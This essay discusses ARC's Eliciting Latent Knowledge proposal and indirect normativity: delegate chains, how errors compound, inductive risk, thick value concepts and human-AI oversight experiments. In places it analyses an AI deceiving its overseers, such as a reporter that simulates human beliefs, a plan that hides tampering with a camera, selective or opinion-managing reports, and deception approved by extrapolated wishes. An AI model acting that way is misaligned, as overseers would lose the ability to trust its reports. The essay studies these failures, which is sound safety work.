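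*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds that an unaligned AI would face much the same problem, since it would have to gather resources for future copies of itself, which would gather more for the copies after them. An aligned AI must also understand what people now mean by "safe" and how they want to change. For most of the chain, then, the calculation might come down to unexciting advice, such as to feed Nora, protect her and save money. This makes the procedure more believable, but it also means that the distant delegates contribute very little until real people have done the thinking.

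### Chance, regret and hypothetical questions

In practice the AI cannot know which Tuesday will follow from a plan, so Nora has to choose between probability distributions over possible delegates. Her choice then depends on how much she prefers one delegate to another. Suppose plan A has a 5 percent chance of ending like plan C. Its expected score is 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is still higher than plan B's 90 for a certain missed meal. If the chance rises to 15 percent, plan A's expected score falls to 85 and she should choose plan B.

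After the first hand-off there are many possible Tuesday Noras, and they may disagree. ARC's suggestion is to choose the next distribution so that

*the expected score it receives from a randomly chosen member of the present distribution is as high as possible.*

This requires a way to combine their scores. Suppose that on half of the possible Tuesdays, Nora met an old friend who lives by the sea. That Nora gives 100 to a future in which she moves to the coast and 0 to one in which she stays. The Nora who met nobody gives moving 40 and staying 60. Averaging the scores favors moving by 70 to 30, but giving each version one vote produces a tie. Averaging makes sense only if a point means the same to both versions, and the chance meeting may have changed how strongly Nora expresses herself. Christiano and colleagues say such questions are not straightforward but believe they can be resolved.

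A later delegate may also find that her situation is poor and that no good tomorrow is available, perhaps because the AI has no way to get her food for the night. She would then wish that the AI had acted differently in the past. The AI needs to account for such wishes, because it must act now to be able to protect people later. But letting later delegates overrule earlier choices makes the procedure much more complicated, and ARC connects these complications with the problem of manipulation.

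The procedure also depends on conditional questions, such as how you would answer some question next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to expect answers to these questions. They find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly. Even so, they think it fairly plausible that getting these answers will remain an open problem after someone solves narrow ELK.

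This gap is substantial because the experiments on hidden knowledge rely on a known right answer, and nobody can observe what a person would have said in a week that never happened. An experimenter could compare groups of people over many similar weeks, but that would give averages, and the procedure depends on what one particular person would say.

### Whether small errors add up

Each delegate chooses her own successor, so a mistake early in the chain could affect everything after it. A simple model shows how serious this could be. Suppose that at each daily hand-off there is a fixed probability *p* of choosing a delegate whose judgment has gone wrong, that the errors are independent, and that no later delegate ever recovers. The share of chains still intact after *n* hand-offs is

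*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

| Chance of error per hand-off | Intact after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 3% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 69% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

To keep 90 percent of chains intact for ten years, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 35,000. Probably no judgment about people is that reliable. The model is crude, however, and the result depends heavily on some of its assumptions.

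The original model assumes that errors are permanent, so in the long run almost no chains remain sound. Suppose instead that the error rate is 1 in 1,000, but a delegate who has gone wrong has a 1 in 100 chance of recovering each day. In the long run, about 91 percent of chains are then sound at any given time. People do recover from bad ideas, often because a friend argues with them or events prove them wrong. The procedure therefore depends heavily on delegates staying open to correction.

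Whether errors are independent matters just as much. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could arise if 10 percent of people err once in 100 hand-offs and the others never do. After ten years, 90 percent of chains would then be intact, instead of the 3 percent expected if everyone erred independently at the same rate. But practically everyone in the error-prone group would have gone wrong, and perhaps nobody would know in advance who belongs to it.

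The length of each step can also vary. With weekly hand-offs and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 59 percent of chains would last ten years without an error. But more can happen to a person in a week than in a day, so she would find it harder to judge her later self and would probably make more errors at each step.

The model also covers only one run of the chain, whereas the AI would presumably repeat its calculation every day, starting from the real person as she is that day. An error in Monday's predictions would then affect only the AI's actions that day, and it could do better on Tuesday unless Monday's action was irreversible. Repeating the calculation would not help if the real Nora had gradually changed for the worse, because each new chain would start from her changed judgment.

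Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors may make the process go wrong. They consider this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable because it also exists in ordinary life. People's everyday choices affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade", in which each self passes things on to the next. With an AI's help, people can still change slowly and cautiously, as they would without one. If future people cannot work out what is good, even after many generations and with whatever tools they have built, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anything else would succeed.

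The comparison is partly fair, since everyone has to trust their future self and a method of steering AI should not have to guarantee wisdom that people would otherwise lack. But it shows that the risks are equal only if the AI leaves the error rate and the chance of recovery roughly unchanged, and there are reasons to doubt this. The AI searches a great many possible tomorrows for the one a person would most trust, whereas in ordinary life she gets whatever tomorrow comes. If her judgment has a blind spot, the search may find a future self who scores well because of that blind spot. ARC acknowledges something similar in a note, saying that a person may do better to delegate to a distribution of people when "adverse selection" makes any single person she picks unusually likely to choose badly.

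The AI also acts on her preferences far more effectively than she could alone, so her mistakes may be harder to undo. But it could also make recovery easier by keeping her healthy, informed and in contact with people who disagree with her. Christiano and colleagues say it is not at all clear whether the approach leads to a good outcome. Their main aim is to keep people who choose the cautious path competitive and relevant.

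### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of basing an AI's goal on people's improved judgment is much older than ELK. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't really help him.

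It is much harder to say what Fred would want in matters he has never heard of. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who must specify the code of a friendly AI. Fred would need years of education, and the Fred of today might not recognize the man he would become. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance", which is short if Fred would readily agree with his educated self's conclusion once someone explained it, and long if he would find it incomprehensible.

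Each hand-off in ARC's procedure is a small step, so Nora can easily understand Tuesday's Nora, but after thousands of hand-offs she may not understand the last delegate at all. Yudkowsky would give such a distant self strong power to say "stop" and much less power to demand something specific. He thinks that if our distant descendants loved cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. The simplest form of ARC's procedure gives full weight to H_limit's opinion, whether it is a warning or a demand. Letting every delegate rate the plans would partly fix this.

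The two proposals also differ in who does the reflecting. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate what humanity as a whole would want and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that serves one person, though they think the same account would apply to a group or a firm. Their AI would mostly wait for real people to reach conclusions, and would predict only as much as it needs to keep people's options open. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to leave options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable.

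The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was already in use by April 2012, when Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise. He imagined a simulated person in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, and defined the AI's goal by whatever that person eventually decided. He did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In *Indirect decision theory*, he gives the general idea as a formula for the utility, or value, of a possible world *w*:

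*U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses indirect normativity in chapter 13, brought the subject to a wider audience. The 2021 procedure keeps the basic structure of Christiano's 2012 formula but replaces the idealized reflection with a chain of people who could come to exist, living in the real world under an AI's protection. It is less precise than the formula, but it relies on questions that an AI with a good model of the world might be able to answer.

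Researchers still dispute whether what people would want on reflection is the right standard. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal rests entirely on what people would want, so an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some well-meant deception. The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty and accuracy, that would hold even if people would want otherwise on reflection.

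The same objection partly applies to ARC's procedure. The AI must answer the delegates' questions honestly, but no rule prevents the last delegate from preferring a plan in which the AI lies to Nora on Monday about something else. Nora could discover the lie by asking, and it would probably affect whom she trusted. But in the simplest version, the AI could still carry out the plan.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, does not assume that what is good for people can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. If Nora's delegates kept changing their minds, there would be no meaningful H_limit, and the score of today's action would depend on where the AI stopped. ARC could answer that the delegates only have to agree about today's action, and that nearly all of them will be glad the AI kept Nora alive and saved her some money, whatever they come to believe.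 That answer works for ordinary days, but it fails when the AI has to take an irreversible action that her possible later selves would disagree about.

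## Whether factual reports can be free of value judgments

ARC's division of labor assumes that one party can establish the facts while another judges how good or bad they are. Christiano and colleagues think the facts they need are straightforward and call them "not philosophically fraught".

Scientists have long held themselves to a similar standard, known as the value-free ideal. Douglas's *Values in Science* describes three challenges to it. Some critics point out that values do shape research. Others doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the values that serve knowledge from moral and political ones. Still others argue that scientists have a duty to consider what happens if they are wrong, and this argument applies directly to an AI that reports on a diamond.

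### How sure the AI must be before it answers

The predictor will rarely be certain. Suppose it puts the probability that the diamond is safe at 0.95, and the owner wants a yes or a no. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot settle such a choice. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester should demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be, before the first atomic explosion, that the bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance that an accepted hypothesis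 is false "inductive risk".

A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that the diamond is safe. If the reporter answers "safe" and the diamond is gone, the owner bears a cost C_miss. If it answers "not safe" and the diamond is there, she bears a cost C_false alarm. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- for answering "safe", (1 − p) × C_miss
- for answering "not safe", p × C_false alarm

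"Safe" is the cheaper answer when (1 − p) × C_miss is less than p × C_false alarm. Adding p × C_miss to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the condition

*p > C_miss / (C_miss + C_false alarm).*

If a missed theft is a loss of 99 and a false alarm is a loss of 1, the reporter should answer "safe" only when the probability that the diamond is there is above 0.99. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss is 4.95 for answering "safe" and 0.95 for answering "not safe", so the reporter should answer "not safe" even though the diamond is very probably there. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the reporter should answer "safe" on the same evidence.

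A reporter that always gives its most probable answer doesn't avoid value judgments. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer this way, and when there are only two possible answers, the more probable one is whichever has a probability above 0.5. That threshold is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. So their definition, which doesn't mention how bad each mistake is, implies that missing the loss of the diamond is no worse than a false alarm.

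If Christiano and colleagues at ARC had to manage a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train many different reporters and treat an action as a problem if any of them reported tampering. They would count such a report as evidence because a reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not just imitating a human. But the rule also produces more false alarms. If ten reporters each raised false alarms on 2 percent of harmless plans, independently of each other, about 18 percent of those plans would trigger at least one. An owner who fears theft far more than losing a harmless plan would accept that rate, but other owners might not.

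### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine to find out whether the whole batch is free of active virus. A physician who may give the vaccine to a child needs more confidence than a veterinarian who may give it to a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both of them, the decision may be wrong for one. Under the physician's stricter standard, for instance, the veterinarian might reject vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can make the right decision.

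Jeffrey's underlying point was that the harm from an error depends on the action it leads to. For example, nobody can say how harmful it would be to be wrong about a vaccine without knowing who will receive it.

The same solution would suit ELK. Suppose the reporter gives a probability of 0.95 that the diamond is still in its display case. A guard should check the case if missing a theft would be 99 times as bad as checking unnecessarily. A curator using the same report should open tomorrow's exhibition if an empty case would be about as bad as canceling it unnecessarily. Overseers could also set their own probability threshold for the AI's search through plans, and change it later without retraining the reporter.

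Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when the hypotheses are about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that scientists don't seem to work this way in practice, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

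A neural network can follow Jeffrey's advice more easily than a scientist can, because it can output a number without first deciding that the number is right. Training can also reward it for reporting the probability it has computed. Suppose the reporter gives a probability *q* that the diamond is safe, and the designers charge it (1 − q)² if the diamond turns out to be safe and q² if it is gone. If the true probability is *p*, the expected charge is

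*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,*

which is lowest when q = p. The designers don't have to say how much a theft would cost.

Some value judgments remain, however. Someone has to decide how long the model should compute before people rely on its number, and that decision matters more for a drug than for belt buckles. The designers also have to choose a penalty. The squared penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty, also common in machine learning, grows without limit as the reporter becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A reporter that cannot get everything right may make different mistakes depending on which penalty it was trained with. Neither penalty distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator, because designers can apply it only where they already know what happened, or think they do.

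### Decisions made before there is a probability to report

Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that the consequences of error matter long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumors. Other pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Each review gave different tumor counts for the same slides. The seven experts in 1990 used a new classification system meant to make diagnoses clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

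A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while calling every borderline growth malignant may lead to expensive regulation that nobody needs. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 review. Hiding which rats got which dose would help, but here that was only partly possible because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver. A regulator who received only a final probability could not have seen or reversed the pathologist's choices.

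The people who label training examples for a reporter are in much the same position. Somebody has to decide how confident they must be before they label a case, and how they should handle a blurred video. If they tend to label blurred videos "safe", the reporter's probabilities of safety may be too high, and the guard and the curator will both rely on those probabilities.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Her reasons concern the form in which advisers must communicate results and the difference between private and public decisions. An AI that reports to overseers is also an adviser. It may compute a probability to many decimal places, but if it tells people that the diamond is "almost certainly" safe, someone has decided which probabilities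 count as "almost certain."

Inductive risk therefore means that someone's values will shape any reporter, but they don't have to be the AI's. People can choose the thresholds, the penalties and the rules for labeling, although the developers who choose them may not be the people who suffer from the mistakes. Douglas also says that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but never count as evidence themselves, a limit that would suit a reporter. For example, the harm a theft would do may raise the threshold for answering "safe", but it must not change the probability the reporter assigns to a theft.

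### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Calling something "safe" can also involve a value judgment. Douglas explains that US regulators assume no dose of a chemical that damages DNA is completely harmless. They therefore set an acceptable level of risk, which when she wrote was one chance in a million of cancer over a lifetime. Someone who calls such a dose safe has both estimated the risk and judged it small enough.

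In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Facts determine whether they apply, but people who use them also give a reason for or against doing something. Hilary Putnam discussed the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who explains a revolt by saying that the king was cruel both describes and condemns him.

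Some philosophers have tried to divide words like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude. If that worked, an AI could report the description and leave the attitude to people. Putnam doubted that anyone could state the neutral part. "Causes great pain" doesn't capture cruelty, because surgeons before anesthetics caused great pain but were not usually cruel, and some cruelty causes no obvious pain.

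ARC's words for how people are doing, such as "healthy" and "happy", seem to be thick as well. A man who has been deaf since birth, lives well and has no wish to hear may call himself healthy, while his doctor may not. They could agree on every fact about his ears, so a yes or no answer from the reporter would favor one person's values over the other's. ARC would not require the model to handle unclear cases, on the ground that something must already have gone wrong when they arise, but nothing has gone wrong in this man's case.

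The overseers can avoid the word "healthy" by asking for a causal history. They can ask whether Nora looks well because she ate and slept, and whether anyone has altered her body or the camera. The answers are much closer to plain facts, and Nora can decide for herself what to call her condition. They also rule out the actors and doubles on ARC's list. This approach works best over a day or so, because people can compare Nora's condition with that of the day before, which they already consider healthy.

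Ordinary causes can also produce bad lives. Suppose that Nora drinks a little more each month, stops calling her sister and spends most evenings asleep in front of the television. Nobody has tampered with anything, and every day has ordinary causes. The AI could truthfully report that nothing unusual had happened, and a careless overseer might conclude that she was fine. A new vaccine, by contrast, might keep her well in a way no one had seen before. Overseers can use a causal history to confirm that they are looking at the real Nora and her real life, but they have to decide whether that life is going well.

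ARC's procedure leaves this decision to people, so the AI can still report facts while humans supply the values, as long as people don't mistake "ordinary" for "good". They would also have to choose the examples that define "ordinary". ARC's plan for detecting anomalies starts from cases in which the diamond really is safe. Applying the plan to people would require a collection of good lives, and someone would have to decide whether to include, for example, a heavy drinker's life.

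Williams thought an outsider could learn how a community applies a thick concept, and predict how its members would apply it to new cases, without sharing their values. An AI could similarly report that Nora's neighbors would call her healthy if they knew everything about her condition. A human simulator would instead report what they would call her given what they actually know.

### Choosing which facts to report

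Even if a reporter avoids every thick word and answers every question correctly, people could still approve a terrible plan because nobody mentioned the important facts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The AI doesn't know that this matters to her, so the pictures don't draw her attention to it, and she ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide. If she does see mass graves, it will probably be in pictures of news broadcasts, and the AI may then learn that she wants killings to stay out of the news.

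Countless facts are true of any plan, and a list short enough to read must omit nearly all of them. To choose which facts to include, whoever makes the list needs some idea of what is important. Rudner mentions a similar argument about science, that researchers make a value judgment when they choose a problem to study. He finds this argument weak and reports the usual answer that the choice comes before the research and is not part of its method.

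ARC can respond in the same way, because people ask the questions in its setup. In the training procedure that Christiano and colleagues sketch, a person looks at the footage and the actions and asks a question she thinks has an unambiguous answer. Her values determine what she asks, but the answer can still be purely factual.

This is a good reply when people know what kind of harm they fear, even if they suspect nothing specific. In Wentworth's example, one question would be enough: "How many people die by violence in each of these worlds?" Christiano and colleagues worry about a factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania, which is so complicated that people can't tell whether it will produce tiny drones designed to kill everyone. People could ask whether each factory makes anything that kills. A few dozen questions about deaths, injuries and imprisonment might reveal most of the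 disasters people can already name.

The reply is weaker for open questions, where the AI must choose which facts to report. "Why does Nora look well?" has countless correct answers, including that the air contains oxygen and that no meteorite has hit her house. An AI that answers "She ate, slept and saw her sister" has picked the causes it expects the questioner to care about. That answer would still be true if Nora's sister had gone into debt to buy the food and the AI had left that out.

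Closed questions avoid most of this problem, but reading the answers takes time. A person who read one answer every ten seconds would read 2,880 in eight hours, which isn't many if the AI is comparing thousands of plans. The overseers would therefore have to write a standard list of questions and let software apply it to every plan. The list would reflect their values, but it would cover only the kinds of harm they had thought of when they wrote it.

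Human overseers might prefer to give the AI one general instruction: "Tell me anything that would change my mind." The AI could respond with only plain facts, and it would certainly report a genocide. But to predict which facts matter to each person, it would need a detailed model of that person's values. If the model were wrong, the AI would leave out important facts even though every answer was true, and the person would have no obvious way to notice. ARC's suggestion of a debate between two AI systems would reduce this danger, but both systems would still choose facts by predicting their effect on the judge, and their wording or ordering of those facts might also influence the judge.

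### Value questions in factual form

Whether a fact would change someone's mind is itself a factual question, though the answer depends on her values. Philosophers have proposed that all questions of value are factual questions of this kind. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analyzed moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everything at stake, and has no special interest in or feelings toward anyone involved. He is also consistent and otherwise a normal person. David Lewis proposed a related theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, and held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, the most important of which is that we imagine it as fully as we can.

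On either theory, "Is plan A better than plan B?" can take the form

*Would judge J, under conditions C, prefer plan A to plan B?*

If the overseers told an AI to report only facts and judged its answers only by their grammar, it could refuse a value question but answer the same question rephrased as a factual one. The rule would then exclude nothing, because people could rephrase any value question this way.

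The two theories can give different answers in the same case. Suppose Nora can afford either her mother's operation or treatment for five strangers, but not both. Firth's ideal observer has no special interest in her mother and may well favor the strangers. Lewis's conditions don't require Nora to stop loving her mother, so after imagining both outcomes as fully as she can, she may still choose the operation. Both predictions could be accurate, so whoever chooses the judge and the conditions has already answered much of the moral question. If Nora asks the AI what she would approve of after reflection, and the AI decides what counts as reflection, it has made that choice for her.

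A better test than grammar is ARC's requirement for narrow elicitation, that the right answer be unambiguous.

| Question | What would settle it | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Where the diamond is | Yes |
| Which plan will Nora choose if she reads this page at noon on Tuesday? | What she chooses | Yes, if she will in fact read it |
| What would Nora approve of after reflection? | Nothing, until someone says what counts as reflection | No |
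| Which plan is better? | People dispute what would settle it | No |

Questions like the second one are forecasts about a particular person in a particular situation, and ARC's procedure depends on them. To evaluate a complex plan, Christiano and colleagues would ask the AI how happy future people will be with the result. They would let the AI act on a prediction of how much the last delegate likes an action, but they would not ask it how good the action's consequences are. The two questions could produce the same ranking of plans.

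"Facts only" must therefore allow the AI to rank plans by value, but it could still mean that the AI doesn't choose the standard. Firth describes his ideal observer in advance, whereas in ARC's chain each delegate chooses the next one, so people decide step by step what counts as good reflection. The difference is real but becomes harder to see further along the chain, because Nora makes only the first choice herself and the AI predicts the rest. A question about the last delegate has a definite answer only if every earlier prediction does.

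Suppose the AI correctly predicts that after a year by the sea, Nora will be glad she moved. She can believe this and still wonder whether her future self will be right or will just have got used to the place. If the AI told her only that moving was the better choice, she would have to accept or reject its judgment without knowing the reasons for it. Requiring the AI to state whose approval it is predicting, and under what conditions, would give "facts only" some practical meaning, although Nora would still have to decide how much weight to give the prediction.

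### Valuing things that may not exist

Wentworth uses the unseen genocide to introduce a more basic difficulty. People want others to actually be happy, even those they will never meet, and not just to believe that they are. Their values therefore depend on the actual state of the world, most of which they can't observe. But people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and they care about things like people and trees, as they understand them, more than about molecules.

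Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal diagram of the world, much like the Bayes nets in ARC's report. She never observes most of its variables. One might be whether a man who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere. She cares about the answer but may never learn it. She chooses her actions to maximize

*E[u(X)],*

where *X* stands for the variables in her own model, *u* for how much she values each state of them, and *E* for the average over what she thinks may be true. An AI that only made this estimate as high as possible could do so by deceiving her. To give her what she really wants, it has to know what each variable in *X* corresponds to in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and Christiano and colleagues consider it essentially the same as ontology identification.

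Her behavior doesn't reveal enough to solve it, because her choices depend on her beliefs and show little about how much she values people she never affects. Some of the variables may also correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses her model of the world, but a better model has no ghosts in it, so her values are no longer fully defined.

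An AI can report facts about things like diamonds and trees and leave people to judge their value. Wentworth thinks that a concept such as "tree" picks out a real pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien could notice that. But some questions assume something that doesn't exist. If a woman leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost and asks whether the ghost is at peace, the truthful answer is that there is no ghost. She may then decide to care about her grandmother's memory, the custom itself or her living relatives. If the AI instead answered "yes" after reinterpreting her question to be about one of these without telling her, it would have made that decision for her.

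Harder cases arise when a word has always referred to several things that occur together, and then one occurs without the others. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function nearly always ended together, so nobody had to say which of them "alive" referred to. Ventilators made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the need for organs to transplant, which are questions of value.

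If a reporter had been asked in 1967 whether such a patient was alive, it could not have answered yes or no without taking a position on what the committee later debated. It could have reported that his heart was beating and that his brain would never recover, and let the people around his bed decide whether to call him alive. They would have understood both facts. But if a future technology separated things for which people had no words, the AI might not be able to describe each one in terms they understood.

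## How informing people changes what they judge

Even if all the AI's answers are true and it can put every relevant fact into words people understand, people still have to form a judgment from those facts. ARC introduced ELK by saying that the predictor knows facts that "would change our evaluation of the predicted future if we learned them". This is easy to accept when the fact is that a diamond was stolen. But most plans have good and bad sides, and people's conclusions about them may depend on how they learned the facts.

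### Whether there is one informed judgment

In the online discussion of ARC's report, one reader thought ARC was assuming that, in every case that matters, there is a judgment a person would make if she knew the facts. The AI's task would then be to tell her the facts or to predict that judgment. The reader doubted that anyone can be in a state of "knowing all the facts", because different ways of informing a person can lead her to different judgments in even mildly interesting cases.

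A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. The two statements are equally true and give the same information, but psychologists have often found that such changes in wording alter what people choose. Descriptions of a complicated plan can differ in many more ways, such as which facts come first and how much detail each one gets.

One possible fix is to average a person's judgments over many ways of informing her. The reader thought this assumed that people are sensible on average. Averaging works when people tend to reach a few reasonable answers however they learn the facts. But sometimes people care about how they are informed and would consider the plain average biased. In other cases their answers vary widely, and he wanted the AI to recognize that they aren't equipped to judge the question and give their opinion little weight.

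Christiano replied that ARC asks only for an AI that avoids unambiguously bad answers. If some way of presenting the facts could lead a person to defensibly agree with the AI, its answer is probably not unambiguously bad. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently but a "wrong" judgment by the AI would be catastrophic. The reader answered that this means a case where people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and he thought such cases exist. An AI might reach them by searching for plans that people approve of.

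Christiano's standard is lenient. Let *T* be the set of honest ways to describe a plan to Nora. Accepting the plan is defensible, on his view, if

*at least one description in T would lead her to accept it.*

A strict standard would require every description in *T* to have that effect. Suppose there are 20 descriptions, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of persuading her to accept a bad plan. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The strict standard would stop nearly all such plans, but it would also stop many good ones. If each description had a 95 percent chance of persuading her to accept a good plan, all 20 would succeed only 36 percent of the time. Descriptions of the same plan overlap, so the true figures would be less extreme.

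Christiano offered his standard as a way to tell whether an answer is clearly wrong. He did not suggest that an AI should look for the description that wins consent. For the diamond, both standards give the same result, since its owner will object to the theft however it is described to her. They give different results for plans with real costs and benefits, which ARC's procedure asks people to compare. The AI could at least warn Nora that her verdict depends on how a plan is described, if it can predict what she would say after hearing other descriptions.

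Another participant in the discussion agreed that a person's beliefs can depend on the path she took to them, even when everything else is the same. He thought ARC had put this problem off without denying it. ELK also fails in cases where the path hardly matters, so researchers can work on those until only the path-dependent cases are left. This order is reasonable, but it means that solving ELK would not by itself produce an informed judge.

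The discussion also covered facts that are too long to tell in full. The AI can then show people only part of them, and their verdict may depend on which part they see. Suppose someone puts a screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond. The AI never mentions the screen, but it reveals something else that makes the owner reject the plan. She reaches the right verdict without learning what happened. If that counted as success, reports would be judged by the verdicts they cause, and an AI could succeed by managing people's opinions.

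### Evidence without a verdict

Experiments can show how much the form of a report matters. In the one closest to ARC's arrangement, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied people who check facts with an AI's help. They took 1,918 sentences that the Gemini model had written in reply to users, each with a trusted label of "accurate" or "inaccurate". They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed.

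The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI could still help people on sentences it was bad at judging itself. They split their raters into ten groups of about 72 people and varied which parts of the AI's output each group saw. One group saw none of it, and another saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts.

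Showing raters the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict from the AI, was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy on the difficult sentences. Raters given this help were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for those without help. The results differ when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was correct.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
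|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases | About the same as with no help | About the same as with no help |

Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning to the quotations helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared. Warning raters that the AI might be mistaken did not prevent this. Raters who saw only the quotations did better when the AI was right and not measurably worse when it was wrong, perhaps because sources can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

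This gives some support to ARC's decision not to ask the AI how good a plan is. If people defer too much to a verdict on whether a sentence is true, they might also defer to "plan A is better", and then the judgment would no longer be theirs. The analogy is limited because nobody has a list of correct answers for how Nora should live. The raters were deciding a question of fact with a known answer, so the experimenters could tell when deference was a mistake.

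The reports also differ in whether people can check them. A rater could open the web page and read the quotation in context, but the owner of the SmartVault has no similar way to check what the AI tells her about the diamond. She has to accept its verdict on the facts, whereas Jain and colleagues found that people did best when they drew the factual conclusion themselves.

The two opposing cases are relevant to ARC's suggestion that AI systems debate which future self a person should trust. In this experiment, the raters who read both cases did no better than those without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only quotations. But each side made its case once and could not answer the other, so a longer debate might be more useful.

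In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer improved their results on the difficult sentences, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and stated confidence, now made those results significantly worse. Jain and colleagues call the right form of help a "moving target". A person who has read an AI's reports for a year may react to them quite differently from someone reading one for the first time, even if the wording is identical.

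People may also have less to add as AI improves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of oversight tasks and found that combining human and AI judgments improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have improved accuracy by at most 8.9 points.

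This counts in favor of ARC's division of labor. Jain and colleagues similarly say that humans are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. But if Nora prefers plan A after one honest description and plan B after another, their claim doesn't settle which plan an AI should treat as her preference.

### Many claims in a short conversation

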